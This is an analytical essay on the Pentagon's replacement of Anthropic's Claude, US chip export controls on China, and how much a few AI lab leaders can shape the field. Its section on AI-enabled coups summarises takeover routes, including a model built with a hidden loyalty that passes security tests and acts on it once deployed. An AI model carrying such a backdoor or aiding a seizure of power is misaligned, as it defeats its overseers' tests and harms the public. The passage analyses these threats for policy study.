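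On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which put the deadline at 1 September. The military kept using Claude in Maven during the war with Iran, according to press sources cited by McNamee. But on 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven, Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

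On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean summary (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The report came 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after the Pentagon's own deadline.

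Frontier labs often match each other's models in much less than 220 days, so most of that time probably went on approvals and on rebuilding what the military had built around Claude. The replacement might have taken less time if it had been urgent, but Claude kept working throughout and the Pentagon had given itself six months.

Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago", but several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify targets, including in operations against Iran. The BBC account comes from a Taiwanese summary, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). The two accounts could both be right if the military had removed Claude from Maven but kept it in other intelligence systems, since Michael acknowledged that a tenth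 of the work remained. But sorting images and suggesting targets is Maven's main job, so they probably do conflict. Michael had a reason to describe the move as quick and easy, and outsiders can't check what the anonymous sources saw.

It is also unclear whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's platform, which didn't let them build agents or connect the AI to their email, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models.

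### Whether OpenAI's limits match Anthropic's

The replacement had a character effect only if OpenAI accepted uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI published extracts from its contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added stricter surveillance terms on 2 March:

| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
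| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other uses | Most lawful uses | All lawful purposes, with some decisions left to humans where the law requires it |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters and cleared OpenAI staff |

The weapons terms differ most. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply regardless of what the law allowed. OpenAI's clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, so it doesn't forbid a weapon from firing by itself if Pentagon policy allows it. OpenAI says its contract locks in today's laws and policies even if the government later changes them. The published extract only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous weapons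 but not for the policies that require human control.

OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on board. This argument holds for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but it is less convincing for a drone with a working data link, which could take instructions from a model in a data centre.

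The first version's surveillance terms barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that it had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new kinds of legal surveillance that AI might allow. After public criticism, Altman reopened talks with the Pentagon. The new terms prohibit deliberately tracking Americans with data bought from companies, and exclude intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) unless they sign a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

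The revision brought OpenAI's position much closer to Anthropic's. But the ban still covers only intentional surveillance, and Amodei had also worried that a model might collect more than its user intended. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week raised further questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had. The claim has some merit on enforcement, because the California court found that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and couldn't technically stop a forbidden use. A looser limit may restrain the military more than a strict one if the supplier can check only the looser one. But outsiders can't tell how well OpenAI's filters work on classified systems, or whether OpenAI would cut off the military in a crisis.

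Anthropic had already turned down a compromise from the Pentagon. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". OpenAI says it doesn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Judging by the published text, OpenAI's limits are clearly weaker than Anthropic's on weapons and fairly close on surveillance.

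OpenAI was only one of the substitutes. According to 吳, Google and xAI also accepted the "all lawful purposes" rule. OpenAI's limits cover only OpenAI's models, so an office that ran into them could switch to a supplier with looser terms. The replacement's effect on what the military may do with AI therefore depends on the least restrictive contract, and the Pentagon has not published any of the contracts in full.

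### Suppliers, staff and courts

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute, because the leading lab changes so often. The Pentagon was already moving towards several suppliers before February, as its agreement with xAI shows, but losing Anthropic made it move faster. The next lab that refuses will have less leverage. Anthropic took seven months to replace because Claude was built into classified systems that had no approved alternative of the same quality. With three approved suppliers in place, the Pentagon might be able to replace any one of them in weeks.

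Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic, Townhall reported, and some also filed a court brief supporting it. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. OpenAI and Google still supplied the military, but criticism led to changes in OpenAI's surveillance terms within three days. Far fewer people would have read OpenAI's contract closely if Anthropic hadn't just refused to sign one, so the refusal probably made OpenAI somewhat more careful.

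Hegseth's supply-chain designation did Anthropic more damage than the loss of the contract. Congress had created the label to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. On 27 February Hegseth went well beyond the law by barring every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, many times the value of the Pentagon contract. Some large partners stayed, including Microsoft, whose lawyers concluded that it could keep selling Claude to everyone except the Pentagon.

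Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted it an injunction in March and decided most of the case in its favour on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism of the government. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was relying instead on a lack of trust in Anthropic.

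On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. As Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, the majority found it reasonable to treat a company as a risk after it refused these uses, and feared that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during an operation. The California court had found that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it. That finding doesn't fully address the appeals judges' concern, because they may have been thinking of a model that refuses a task because of how Anthropic trained it.

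At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On that reasoning, the Pentagon could designate almost any AI company it had fallen out with. Seventeen former national security officials raised a similar objection in October, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in a later article. Other labs now have to expect that refusing the military could harm them far more than losing a contract would.

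On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings before. A victory would reduce Anthropic's losses but wouldn't restore its place at the Pentagon, since even the California court left the military free to choose its suppliers.

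### What the refusal changed

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier before, when Google left Project Maven, an early version of the same effort, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Staff protests, including a letter signed by thousands of employees, persuaded Google to announce in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March. Google also pledged not to build AI for weapons. The government didn't punish Google for leaving, so the company lost little more than the contract. Other companies, including Palantir, carried on the work. Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, and a year later it was among the companies the Pentagon turned to in place of Anthropic.

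In both cases the military kept developing and using AI. Anthropic's refusal didn't interrupt that use, because Claude stayed in service until its replacements were ready. At most, the refusal delayed the two uses Anthropic had forbidden by the seven months that other models took to arrive, and by less wherever Grok was good enough. It may not have delayed them at all, since OpenAI says the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and Anthropic says that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude. The refusal did keep Claude out of any such use, which matters if Claude would have done the job badly or if, like Williams, one thinks a company is specially responsible for what it does itself.

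Replacing Anthropic took the Pentagon months of work. The switch missed a deadline, and staff lost a model they knew well. The Pentagon hasn't published how much the switch cost. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million and, by its own account, billions in other business.

The Pentagon and Anthropic could still have reached an agreement. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If they had agreed, Anthropic might have kept some version of its limits, and the Pentagon would not have needed to replace it. The government also kept dealing with Anthropic where the company was harder to replace. According to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April.

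## How much US chip export controls changed China's progress

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because several other companies sold comparable models. A Chinese lab that can't buy American AI chips has far fewer alternatives. Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuits. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the chips with data. Before the United States restricted sales, Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

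These companies are all in the United States or in places that rely on it for security, and American export rules also cover many foreign goods made with American technology. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), ideas about AI leak quickly, but leads in lithography have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody has fully written down. A government that controls lithography machines may be able to keep rivals behind for years, much longer than the months a lab can keep an announced capability to itself.

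The United States can't fully control China's access to chipmaking equipment alone. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of this equipment in 2023, and China could have bought more of it if either had refused. American policy can also change, either under a new administration or within months under the same one.

### What American companies may sell

The rules have changed often since 2022:

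| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocked sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Blocked the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Halted sales of the much weaker H20, then allowed them again three months later |
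| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad |

The Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

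The January 2026 policy, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips up to about a third more powerful than the H200. The bureau normally refuses licences for anything more powerful. A seller has to show that its exports won't make American customers wait longer for chips, and it can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the shipments.

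Few H200s reached China even after Washington approved them. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October and then stopped. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large imports.

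If Nvidia had received $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the report overstates how many there were. The January policy still seems to be in force, but Nvidia has no plans to ship more chips under it.

### How China replaced the missing chips

Chinese-made chips are the most obvious substitute, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits their production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even that output depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and on slower alternatives. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch AI estimates, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory makers should then catch up,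 but Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030.

Stockpiling also reduced the effect of the early controls. The hedge fund that founded DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it built R1 on, with 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. But stockpiles run out, and by November Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

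Smugglers have probably supplied far more. Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually based on how many operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI relied mainly on indictments and press reports, so it had to guess how much smuggling went undetected. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, also extrapolated from known cases and arrived at a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, or about 10% of the capacity China could use for training (range 1 to 40%).

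Trade records provide a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The trade seems to have grown in 2026. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), finds at least about $11 billion of suspicious shipments in that year's public statistics. It also notes that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending.

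The 75-fold gap is weaker evidence than it looks because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a legal shipment through a third country also creates a mismatch. The figures also include ordinary servers. The prices are more convincing because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly a million H100s, within Epoch AI's range.

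Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in other countries. How much they rented is the least certain figure of all. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese firms could be using between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the capacity that was commercially available to rent, so it could be correct only if no one else was renting any.

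The November 2026 rule targets this route. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more processing power than the equivalent of about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, through which the government fears chips may be diverted.

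Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but the rule affected business immediately. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train more of their models in China and to run them for customers abroad.

A final way to make up for a shortage of chips is to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes how the company rearranged its calculations to work around the H800's slow connections between chips. Such methods also help competitors. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1, so the methods DeepSeek developed because of the shortage may have made training cheaper for American labs too.

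### How much compute the controls cost China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up these routes, including rented capacity, and estimates that China can use about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from domestic chips and foreign cloud services. A second ChinaTalk analysis counted the work China's AI industry does rather than the chips it has, and arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author warns that the two estimates could agree by coincidence and both be wrong, and the second relied heavily on guesswork. Their agreement also can't show whether China is short of chips, because a count of work being done leaves out work that companies never began for lack of chips.

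To estimate the effect of the controls, we compare the chips China has with those it would have bought without them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That estimate left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its data in April 2026. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's 5% share was about one million. Including smuggled chips raises China's compute to between 1.7 and two million H100-equivalents, or 8 to 10% of the world total.

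In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other countries affected by the controls had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept a 20% share of the world's compute, they would have owned about four million H100-equivalents, and the controls would have reduced that number by at least half. But American companies increased their spending much faster than Chinese ones after 2022, and they could probably have done so without the controls. If Chinese companies could have afforded only a 12% share, they would have owned 2.4 million, and the controls would have reduced that number by about 17 to 30%. The true loss is probably between these estimates, and Chinese companies made up for part of it by renting chips.

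Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a lot of compute to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge partly to having used less compute in training.

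These statements leave little doubt that the controls hurt, even though a company whose models are behind has a reason to blame a chip shortage. The statements conflict with the Chinese government's message that the country can manage without American technology, and Tencent's unspent budget is hard to explain as an excuse. It remains unclear how many months the controls set China back.

### Compute and algorithms

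The effect of the export controls depends on how much of AI's progress comes from using more compute and how much from better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) put the results of many tests on a common scale and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match a given model to about a sixth each year.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Anthropic has argued for strict export controls, so it had little reason to play down the importance of chips.

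If Kaplan is right, a shortage of chips doesn't stop China from training a frontier model. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed. That is just over 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. A single company might still struggle, because China's chips are spread among many developers and domestic chips are more often defective. One of the internet companies with 10,000 new H200s would need nearly ten months to do the same run on those chips alone.

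A simple model shows how a shortage of compute turns into a delay. Suppose a Chinese lab has *S* times less compute than an American one but uses equally good algorithms. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year and each lab's compute grows *c* times, the Chinese lab is behind by

log *S* / log(*ac*)

years. With a tenfold shortage, a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms and a threefold yearly growth in compute, the lag is just under ten months. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the same shortage would cause a lag of 15 months. Rapid algorithmic progress therefore makes chip controls less effective, provided that the better algorithms reach China.

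Algorithmic improvements may not arrive, or they may arrive late. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and will probably discover fewer improvements. If Chinese algorithms improve fourfold a year instead of sixfold, then after two years the lag in the example grows from just under ten months to about 13, and it keeps growing.

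Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the gap hasn't visibly widened so far. Chinese labs have probably kept up by learning from American ones as well as through their own research, so the controls would matter more if American labs slowed down or stopped publishing. Arbel and Tokson argue that America's lead rested largely on compute until OpenAI released o1, which moved the competition to algorithms and gave Chinese labs room to innovate. But learning by trial and error, the method behind o1 and R1, also takes a great deal of compute as developers extend it to longer tasks, so having more chips is still an advantage.

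### Whether the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers

Critics say the controls gave Huawei the customers it needed. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". By August domestic chips led the Chinese market, and James (2026) thought Nvidia had come back too late (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

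Huang had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but his argument is sound, if incomplete. When Nvidia had 90% of the market, Chinese companies had little reason to buy worse domestic chips and rewrite their software for them. The controls gave them a reason, and their orders pay for the next generation of Chinese chips.

A larger market share for Chinese chipmakers doesn't mean that China has more compute. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a million H100-equivalents in a year without the controls, 10% of them domestic. With the controls, they buy only 400,000, 60% of them domestic. Chinese chipmakers then sell 240,000 instead of 100,000, but the country's AI developers get 600,000 fewer in total. People could cite this outcome as evidence either that the controls backfired or that they worked.

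The controls also held Chinese chipmakers back. The bans on finished chips raised demand for Huawei's products, but the bans on lithography machines and memory limited how many it could make and how good they were. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay well behind through 2030 even if it keeps to its plans and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain, especially since Chinese engineers could develop their own lithography machines.

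Some of the growth in China's chip industry would have happened without US export controls. China set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first large AI training chip in 2019. The controls probably sped up an effort that was already under way, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, importing them would have added about a fifth to China's compute, but China refused them. The earlier controls may have caused some of this refusal, since Beijing had seen Washington cut off one chip after another and had good reason not to depend on the next one. But Beijing also wants its own chipmakers to have customers, and it might have limited imports even if Washington had never restricted anything. In that case, lifting the controls in 2026 would have changed little, even though imposing them in 2022 changed a lot.

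### Why before and after can't settle it

Comparing Chinese AI before and after October 2022 would mix the effect of the export controls with that of a worldwide AI boom, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only 54 days after the first controls. The controls also took effect gradually, as Chinese companies used up their stockpiles and Washington closed one gap after another. Chinese models have improved enormously since 2022, but they might have improved even more without the controls, so this progress doesn't show that the controls failed.

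Comparing China with countries that can buy any chip shows at least that chips alone aren't enough. Amazon can get chips easily, yet on 3 December 2026 its best open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's. The two companies also differ in talent, strategy and willingness to copy, so this comparison is weak evidence of how Moonshot would have done with Amazon's chips.

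A better approach would be to compare Chinese labs with one another. The November rule affects labs that rent chips abroad much more than those that train at home, and the labs had little time to prepare for its final form. Researchers could record how much each lab rented before 19 November, then measure whether the heavy renters fall behind the others after the February deadline. If both groups' models had been improving at the same pace and the heavy renters then fell two months behind, two months would be a reasonable first estimate of the delay caused by losing rented compute.

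This comparison would probably underestimate the new rule's effect. Labs that lose their rented chips will compete for domestic ones, which would raise prices for every lab in China, including those in the comparison group. The labs that lose chips could also copy what the other labs publish. The biggest practical obstacle to the comparison is that Chinese labs rarely disclose where they train their models, and the rule gives them another reason not to.

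## Whether having few decision-makers gives each one unusual influence

Export controls can slow China partly because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them. Only a handful of companies train the leading AI models, also, and a few people run each one. Those people and their staff can use the strongest models before anyone else. If AI takes over much of the research, a lab's leaders will also need fewer employees, so fewer people will be able to object. On this view, one chief executive's decision could shape a technology that affects billions of people.

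### How few there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the compute of five top frontier developers. Another Epoch AI article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, names the five with the most compute as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta. It estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than a million.

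Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022 to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these five owners for compute. If either lab closed, the owners would still have most of its chips and could rent them to a rival, so this kind of concentration makes a lab easier to replace.

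Control is narrower still inside Anthropic. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Only one of its five classes of common stock was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amodei and six others belong to an entity called Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Ben Mann, whom the company still calls a cofounder, is not one of the seven (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

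The seven founders' majority of votes doesn't give them complete control. It covers general shareholder matters, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The argument from speed

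MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason to think that whoever runs these companies and governments when AI becomes much more capable will matter more than their predecessors did. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will take over most of the thinking that research requires, and will then fit a century of technological progress into a decade or less.
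2. That progress will force decisions that are hard to reverse, faster than institutions can handle them.
3. The people in charge when it starts will make many of those decisions, because replacing them takes too long.
4. Some of those people would act much more responsibly than others.

If all four are true, helping responsible people into these positions beforehand could have large and lasting effects.

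The first premise rests on a comparison of growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI can do grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times cheaper to run and the supply of chips to run them grows 2.5-fold. They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for experiments that can't be sped up. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or almost ten million-fold over ten years.

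That leaves a lot of room for error in the growth rates. But the ten years begin only once AI can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, and people disagree much more about when that will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it within two decades, and possibly well within one.

To illustrate the second premise, they imagine the past century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

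The third premise involves replaceability. A board can dismiss a bad chief executive and voters can remove a bad president, but finding a successor takes months or years. If technology advances ten times as fast, a six-month search for a new chief executive would span what is five years of change at today's pace.

A lab's lead may also matter more if growth keeps accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a small initial lead then becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose a lab's output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), which grows ever faster as the time *t* approaches *T*, and a rival follows the same curve two months behind. Ten months before *T*, the leader produces 1.2 times as much as the rival (12/10). Two months before *T*, it produces twice as much (4/2). The rival becomes a worse substitute for the leader even though it stays two months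 behind.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer little evidence for the fourth premise beyond the observation that some leaders are more responsible than others. Some leaders surely have more responsible characters, but it is harder to say whether they would act more responsibly under pressure. The paper itself describes how competition could favour the least conscientious companies and countries.

### AI-enabled coups

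A more specific argument comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could do the work of those people, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then take power in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

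- A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone at an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into a model, which passes its security tests and acts on that loyalty after the military has deployed it.
- A few insiders keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

Each route depends on a further assumption. The first assumes that machines can largely run the armed forces. The Pentagon took seven months to replace one company's language models with those of other companies, which suggests that handing whole military functions to AI would take much longer. However, a leader planning a coup might skip the usual approvals.

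The hidden-loyalty route depends on someone getting a compromised model past every test, and it works best when a single supplier serves the whole government. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent companies. The Pentagon is already doing this, but for reasons other than preventing a coup.

Exclusive access has been brief so far. GPT-5.5 came out within 23 days of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and was nearly as good at hacking, and a comparable downloadable model followed in seven months. Three weeks could still be enough for a group that had prepared, and the acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would make three weeks more valuable. Davidson and his co-authors want labs to share their strongest systems with several outside parties so that no group has a monopoly, but sharing would give more small groups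 the means to do damage.

For now, governments can overrule the labs. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. A chief executive who can lose his best products that quickly is not close to taking over the state, and the head of a government that can give such orders is more likely to do so.

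### When national leaders die in office

Historians have long argued about whether leaders change events or merely preside over them. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used economic growth to test the question. Like the later studies of leading scientists, they relied on deaths, because a recession can make a leader lose an election but doesn't cause heart attacks or plane crashes. They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. After excluding assassinations and cases with too little data, they had 57 deaths.

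For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They expected some deaths to be followed by faster growth and others by slower, so they measured whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. If successive leaders are equally good, or if leaders have no effect, the change has a variance of 2*σ*²/*T*, where *σ* is the usual yearly variation in growth and *T* is five years. If leaders do matter, the ratio of the actual variance to this figure is

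*J* = 1 + *Tθ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*σ*²

Here *θ* is how much growth changes when a leader is one standard deviation better, and *ρ* is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. Jones and Olken found a *J* of 1.31. If *σ* is six percentage points and *ρ* is zero, *θ* is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a very large effect for one person.

Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, where *J* was 1.62 and *θ* about 2.1 points, but detected no effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties and absent in those with them. It was also much stronger where there was no legislature. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of death five or six years earlier, and the unusual changes disappeared.

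These results fit the idea that leaders matter when nobody around them can say no. But the formula shows that the result for democracies could also arise because successive leaders are similar. If a leader's successor is very similar, *ρ* and *J* are both close to 1, however much power each leader has. With *θ* at 1.5 points and *ρ* at 0.8, *J* would be only 1.06, and 57 deaths could not reliably distinguish that from no effect. Voters or party members who choose one leader may well choose a similar one next. Under either explanation the leader is replaceable, since *J* depends on how much leaders differ from their substitutes.

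Founders who hold a majority of votes look more like autocrats without a legislature than like elected presidents. But *Leader Value Added*, a later study of national leaders, notes that even autocrats usually rely on the support of different groups, and a lab's founders rely on staff and suppliers who can go elsewhere. More importantly, a lab's customers can switch to a rival the same day, while Mozambicans who suffered under a bad president could not easily put their economy under another government. Jones and Olken's results suggest that a powerful founder can greatly change a lab, but they don't show that he can greatly change the field.

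### The five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had as much formal power over a frontier lab as anyone. They controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

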